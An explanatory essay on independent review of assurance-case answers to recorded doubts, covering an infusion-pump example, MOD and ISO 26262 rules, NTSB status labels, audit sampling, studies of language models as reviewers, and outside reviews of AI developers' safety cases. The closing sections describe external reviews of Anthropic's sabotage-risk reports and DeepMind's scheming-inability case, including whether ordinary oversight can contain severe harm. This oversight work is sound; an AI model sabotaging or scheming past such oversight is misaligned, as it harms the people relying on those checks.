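The engineers who answer a doubt usually know the system best, but they also want to finish the job, so someone else should check their answer. For the pump, that could be the reviewer who raised the doubt, an independent assessor or a regulator.

| Who checks | What they know | What they gain from closure | Can they refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
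| Author of the case | The most about the pump, including things the record leaves out | An earlier launch and less work | Yes, but they have little reason to |
| Person who raised the doubt | Exactly what worried her | Usually nothing, and she may want to be proved right | Only if the company gives her a say |
| Independent assessor | How similar devices fail, but only what the company reveals about this one | Perhaps another contract, if the company pays them | They can refuse to sign, but the company may be free to carry on |
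| Regulator | What good and bad cases from other companies look like | Little, apart from relief from pressure to approve products quickly | Yes, if the law requires its permission |

The author should still check first, because he can fix a weak answer before anyone else reads it. The person who raised the doubt is the best judge of whether the answer addresses it. But she shouldn't have the final say, since she may know little about, say, pressure sensors, or may work for the manager who wants her to agree. A sensible compromise is to ask for her written opinion and keep it in the record even if someone overrules her. The engineers who objected to the shuttle's O-rings had no such record for their opinions, which stayed in memos.

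Assessors and regulators are under less pressure to launch, but they also know less about the system. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it is to review a case from outside. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in all this may end up commenting on its presentation. Independence is therefore not enough to ensure a proper check. For example, the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off reports it hadn't read.

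### Who can refuse in British defence projects

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of signature on the report that summarizes a safety case. People who "agree" the report confirm that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know. People who "endorse" it confirm that it meets policy and good practice. The person who "authorises" it accepts responsibility. If the pump company used these terms, a sensor specialist could agree that the report described the tests fairly without taking responsibility for an alarm that failed to sound.

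A safety committee reviews the report, as does an Independent Safety Auditor if the project has one. A project official with delegated authority for safety then authorises it, after making sure that the team has satisfactorily resolved any problems the committee or auditor raised. The official may reject independent advice, but must explain why in a written argument with clear evidence. If advisers keep raising a safety concern and the project keeps discounting it, a more senior person must endorse the decision to discount it. Under these rules, a manager who overruled the pump reviewer would have to justify the decision in writing with evidence, rather than simply write "no concern".

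The main weakness is that the official who decides whether a problem has been resolved is also responsible for delivering the equipment. MOD partly compensates for this. If a project can't deal with a serious hazard or make a strong enough argument, and the people involved can't settle the matter, the project or the auditor should ask the relevant defence regulator to help arbitrate. The regulator's sanctions range from requesting corrective action to withdrawing the approvals needed to operate the equipment. For army equipment, the person responsible for operating it must also sign the safety case, which is a good idea because operators bear the consequences if an answer is wrong.

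A table in the MOD's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011) shows how much the powers of outside bodies can differ. When a new system was about to enter service, the authorities that release equipment for use could block it, or "Red Card" it. The panel that reviews the safety of explosives could only endorse the safety case or decline to. Whoever was responsible for a particular ship or aircraft could keep the system off it, but couldn't stop the system from entering service elsewhere.

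Nobody outside a project had a Red Card at the two earlier points where MOD decided whether to continue it. The officials who scrutinized those decisions saw only the business case's short summary of the safety report. Users faced no danger yet, because there was no equipment to operate. But a badly closed doubt about the basic design could get past both decisions, and fixing the design would be more expensive by the time anyone had the power to object.

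### How independent should an assessor be?

Complete independence is expensive and often unnecessary. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires more independence where the danger is greater, on a scale from I0 to I3. At I1, the reviewer must be a different person from whoever did the work. At I2, the reviewer must also come from a different team, with a different direct manager. At I3, the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

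The standard also grades hazards from A to D, with D the most dangerous. A safety case for a grade D hazard needs a review at level I3, while level I2 is enough for grade C. Someone from another department can meet the I3 requirement, so a manufacturer doesn't have to hire an outside firm. An internal reviewer can see confidential documents and may understand the product well. But everyone in the company may lose money if the launch is late, including a reviewer from another department.

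If the pump company followed the same principle, a colleague could check the answer to a doubt about a serial number. The answer about partial blockages would have to be checked by someone whose manager has no stake in the launch date, because an alarm that fails to sound could kill a patient.

### When the body that raised the problem decides

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and sends safety recommendations to regulators, companies and others. It can't force recipients to follow a recommendation, but they can't close one themselves. The Board determines each recommendation's status, according to NTSB's *Status Explanation*, so the body that raised the problem also decides whether the answer is good enough.

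| NTSB label | When the Board uses it | A similar answer about the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do something that would comply once it is finished | "We will test partial blockages next quarter" |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to reconsider | "Senior engineers consider partial blockages covered" |
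| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the Board recommended | The company has run suitable tests and fixed any faults |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees, and the Board expects no more progress from discussion | The company refuses to run the tests |

Under these rules, a recommendation stays open until the recipient has carried out its plan, even if NTSB considers the plan entirely acceptable. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has a similar rule. CSB also requires a written timetable before it will call a planned action acceptable, and its board acts on staff recommendations about each response.

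The label "Closed, unacceptable action" is useful because it lets investigators end a dispute without implying that the problem was solved. The NTSB can also use it when a recipient has missed the Board's time limits. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports 67 acceptable closures and nine unacceptable ones for 2025. If all 76 had been labelled only "closed", the nine failures, about one in eight, would have looked like successes. Outcomes can be just as mixed within a single batch. When NTSB (2019) announced the closure of eight recommendations from its list of most wanted improvements, six had led to satisfactory action, one had ended with unacceptable action, and the Board had replaced the other with a newer recommendation that was still open.

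The Board can also return to old recommendations after a new accident. In 2009, a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. In a section of the NTSB accident report titled *Previously Issued Recommendations Reclassified in This Report*, the Board changed the status of several earlier recommendations to unacceptable. It closed two of these, both from 2003, as unacceptable and replaced them with a new recommendation, so someone still had to fix the problem.

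An accurate label doesn't protect anyone by itself. The NTSB can only publicize a refusal, while the British nuclear regulator can stop construction until it accepts an answer. The pump company could borrow from both by letting an assessor from outside the project decide the status of serious doubts and by stopping shipments while any are open. A senior manager who wanted to ship anyway could accept the risk in writing under their own name, but couldn't change the label to "closed".

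### What should an auditor read?

Nobody can reread every closure in a large record, so an auditor has to choose a sample. If a fraction w of closures are weak and the auditor recognises a fraction r of the weak ones, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of n is:

P(catch at least one) = 1 − (1 − r × w)ⁿ

Suppose 10% of closures are weak. A random sample of 22 includes at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%. But an auditor who recognises only half of the weak ones catches one with a probability of 1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%. She would need to read 45 closures to get back to 90%. (The formula assumes that the record is much larger than the sample.)

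| Share of closures that are weak | Chance of catching one in 22 if the auditor recognises all of them | Chance if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 68% |
| 5% | 68% | 43% |
| 1% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose an auditor recognises half of the weak closures they read. If they check 22 closures and find no weak ones, they still can't confidently rule out that one closure in five is weak, which would mean 80 weak closures in a record of 400. Recognising half may be optimistic, given how few fallacies the two readers both spotted in Greenwell and colleagues' study.

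Random sampling is good for estimating how carefully a team closes doubts, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous mistake. Suppose the pump's record contains 400 closures, 20 of them for serious doubts, and the only weak closure is for the serious doubt about partial blockages. A random sample of 22 has a 5.5% chance of including it. An auditor who reads all 20 closures of serious doubts is certain to see it. She should then read another 22 at random from the remaining 380, because the team may have labelled a serious doubt as minor.

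Closures that rest on an opinion or a promise deserve more of the auditor's attention than those backed by test results. Doubts closed just before a launch, like the one about Challenger's O-rings, also deserve extra attention. The auditor herself should choose which entries to read, after the team has finished the record, so that nobody can tidy them up first.

For each closure, the reviewer needs to open the evidence and not just confirm that a file exists, because the test report for the pump, for example, might describe an earlier model. She can then apply the five questions from the adequacy test and ask whoever raised the doubt whether the answer meets it. If she finds a weak answer, she should read more closures by the same person or on the same grounds, because one bad answer suggests there are others.

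The record also has to show who was involved. Gohar and colleagues want their form to list the expertise of the people and software that contributed to a defeater, and the challenges they made. To protect privacy, they recommend recording people's professional backgrounds but not their names. An auditor would also need to know who approved the closure, which has no separate field on the form. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the engineer who wrote the answer also accepted it. A job title would be enough if only one person held it.

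A company can test its auditors by adding deliberately weak rebuttals to a copy of the record and counting how many the auditors catch. This would replace the assumed 50% with a measured figure and show which weak rebuttals fool people most often. However, made-up mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Can software check the answers?

An ordinary program can do some of this work, such as listing closed doubts that have no evidence attached, promised tests that are overdue, and closures that the author approved himself. But it can't assess whether 50 tests with a half-closed clamp resemble what happens in hospitals, so researchers have looked at whether language models could help with that judgement.

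Yu and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to review four assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump that delivers painkillers. The models judged each case by four criteria, such as whether a reader could follow the argument and whether it withstood criticism. The researchers tried three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which gave 960 reviews. One researcher then graded every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

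The models wrote informative reviews when the prompt gave them step-by-step instructions. The reviews that criticized the arguments were less useful, with average grades between 2.7 and 3.55 on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. The models also disagreed about how good the cases were. Their agreement scores were between −0.16 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A company that wanted a favourable review could therefore have tried several models and used the most favourable result.

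The pump case included an unsupported claim that the designers had mitigated "overinfusion", meaning that a patient gets too much of the drug. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the best reviews overall, flagged this claim and suggested adding test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but also wrongly flagged a claim about underinfusion as unsupported, seemingly because the two claims had the same label in the diagram. All four models missed some unsupported claims, though an ordinary program could have found these by looking for claims with nothing below them.

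Several models also objected to evidence because they couldn't see the documents it came from. The documents weren't public, so the researchers couldn't provide them. A human auditor couldn't judge the evidence without them either, so better models won't solve the problem unless someone also gives them the test reports.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a survey for NASA, covers 14 earlier works that proposed using language models to write arguments, think of defeaters or translate arguments into a form that other software could analyse. None proposed using them to judge the answers to recorded doubts. Eight of the works tested how well the models performed, but Graydon and Lehman found none of the tests convincing. Some tests used questions about notation that online manuals answer. Others checked whether a model could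 reproduce what people had written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found for an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in these tests came from papers that predated the models' training data, so the models might have seen the answers.

Graydon and Lehman also question the common suggestion that a person should supervise the model. Checking a model's review is a different task from writing one, and researchers don't know how well people do it. A tired engineer might accept a fluent review without opening the evidence. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with simpler aids. For example, a checklist of common defeaters might help a human reviewer just as much.

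Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to automate a related task, assessing the quality of doubts. They used 171 doubts that GPT-4 had generated about a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Two people had graded each doubt from 0 to 2 on whether it explained what was wrong, where and why. The two graders often disagreed. For example, they gave the same "why" grade to 42 of 75 cruise control doubts, or 56%, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance.

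Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mainly on doubts that both people had graded alike, then tested it on the disputed ones. Their headline average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, compares the program with both people together. Against either person alone, the same version scored between 0.43 and 0.69. Of 50 disputed doubts about the collider, the program gave 47 the top grade for explaining what was wrong, whereas one person gave that grade to 23 and the other to 42. The program may have learned little more than that top grades are common.

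This study is about the quality of doubts, not of the answers to them. The answer "senior engineers consider partial blockages covered" would be just as weak if the reviewer had described her concern perfectly. The disagreement between the two people probably matters for rebuttals too. If experts can't agree on which answers are good, a program trained on their grades will reproduce their inconsistency.

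Language models have improved a lot since these experiments, so today's models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. A more relevant test would give them real doubts, the evidence, and a mix of good and deliberately weakened answers, then count how many weak answers they catch and how many good ones they reject. A company could run this test on its own records before relying on a model. In the meantime, a model could suggest which closures an auditor should read first. The auditor should also keep reading a random sample to look for weak closures the model didn't flag.

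### Who has checked AI developers' arguments?

AI developers have started to let outsiders examine their arguments about risk. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions of the report, an internal review by an Anthropic team, and sample data from its earlier tests of the models' behavior.

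METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from February and a revision that Anthropic sent in March. METR published a review of each, explained the differences, and promised another review if the final public version contained changes that affected its opinion. This handles a changing record well because readers can tell which version the reviewer approved.

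METR had better access than most outsiders get. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the report, and METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence the public can't see. METR also assessed how much text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the company had struck a fair balance with the public interest, and how much the missing text mattered. Readers who can't see the evidence can at least learn whether someone outside the company thinks the omissions are reasonable.

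METR could reopen a doubt in public, as it did when it criticized Anthropic's staff survey, but it couldn't make Anthropic wait until the doubt was answered. It published its first review when Opus 4 and 4.1 were already in use, and its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report in March, after the model's release in February. METR's position is closer to the NTSB's than to that of a regulator with a Red Card. It also has less control than the NTSB, because Anthropic keeps the record and decides what to write in it about each doubt.

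The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case had much less access. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper at the end. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they had no hazard analysis or description of the complete system. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case when deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. If they had been in close contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. Instead, they spent much of their time trying to fill the gaps themselves.

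The reviewers still found a weakness that matters for closing doubts. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples". They found only a short analogy with how companies oversee their employees, with no formal threat model or worked examples. A reader who trusted the label would have thought the claim was much better supported than it was.

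The reviewers also looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither incident required exceptional stealth. The CrowdStrike case is strong evidence that one change can cause enormous harm under ordinary oversight. Knight Capital is weaker evidence because its losses were below the reviewers' financial threshold of $1 billion for severe harm.

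To stay independent of each other and the developer, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down concerns before the group discussed it. They recommend that reviewers also estimate the remaining risks before seeing the developer's estimates, to avoid being influenced by them. But one of the six reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had co-developed Assurance 2.0, the method they used to judge the case. Some of their complaints were about notation rules that people who prefer other methods might not share.

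Payment can also affect independence. METR is a nonprofit whose policy has been not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This policy removes the most obvious reason to please a developer. But METR still depends on developers for access, so a company that disliked its conclusions could invite someone else next time. Reviewers of published cases, like the six who examined DeepMind's, don't need an invitation, but they see only what the company publishes.

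### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

A developer that can choose whether to have a review can avoid one when its answers are weak. California's legislature tried to prevent this with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, calls for signatories to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and can't find any. An assessor working under either scheme could check closed doubts as part of a broader review.

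Developers are under intense commercial pressure to release models quickly, and a good review can take months, as the review of DeepMind's case did. But those reviewers started from scratch. An assessor who joined a project early and read only the serious closures before release could probably finish much sooner. If a company still had no time for anyone to check its answers about catastrophic risks, that would be a reason to delay the release.

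Companies also have secrets to protect, including details that would help attackers. DeepMind's reviewers accept this and suggest that developers state publicly that confidential evidence exists, explain what it supports, and show it to trusted reviewers. METR's work with Anthropic suggests that this is practical, at least with a company that wants to cooperate. A developer could mislead its assessor by leaving out the most damaging documents, so a compulsory scheme would need a legal right to ask for them and penalties for hiding them.

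Outside criticism could also make developers less honest. DeepMind's reviewers acknowledge that publishing their criticisms might discourage companies from sharing safety cases. A legal duty to share safety cases would prevent that, but a company could respond by recording fewer doubts, because every open doubt would give the assessor something to criticize. Assessors should therefore look for doubts that are missing from the record and treat a short list with some suspicion.

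There may also be too few qualified people. The DeepMind review needed expertise in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, and some of the six had never worked on safety cases before. If the law required reviews before enough people could do them well, companies might hire whoever was cheapest and quickest. Requiring reviews of only the few most dangerous models at first would keep the demand for assessors manageable.

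Managers may also feel less responsible once an outsider has approved their work. Under MOD rules, a project remains responsible for safety even when it follows an adviser's or regulator's advice. A law on AI could include the same rule, so that a developer couldn't defend a badly closed doubt by pointing to the assessor's signature.

The details of a compulsory scheme would matter more than the requirement itself. If the developer chooses the assessor, pays the fee directly and decides which documents to share, the assessor has reason to be lenient and little ability to find weak answers. A regulator could instead appoint the assessor and collect the fee from the developer. The assessor would choose which closed doubts to review, and the developer would have to answer any serious doubt the assessor reopened before it could release the model.
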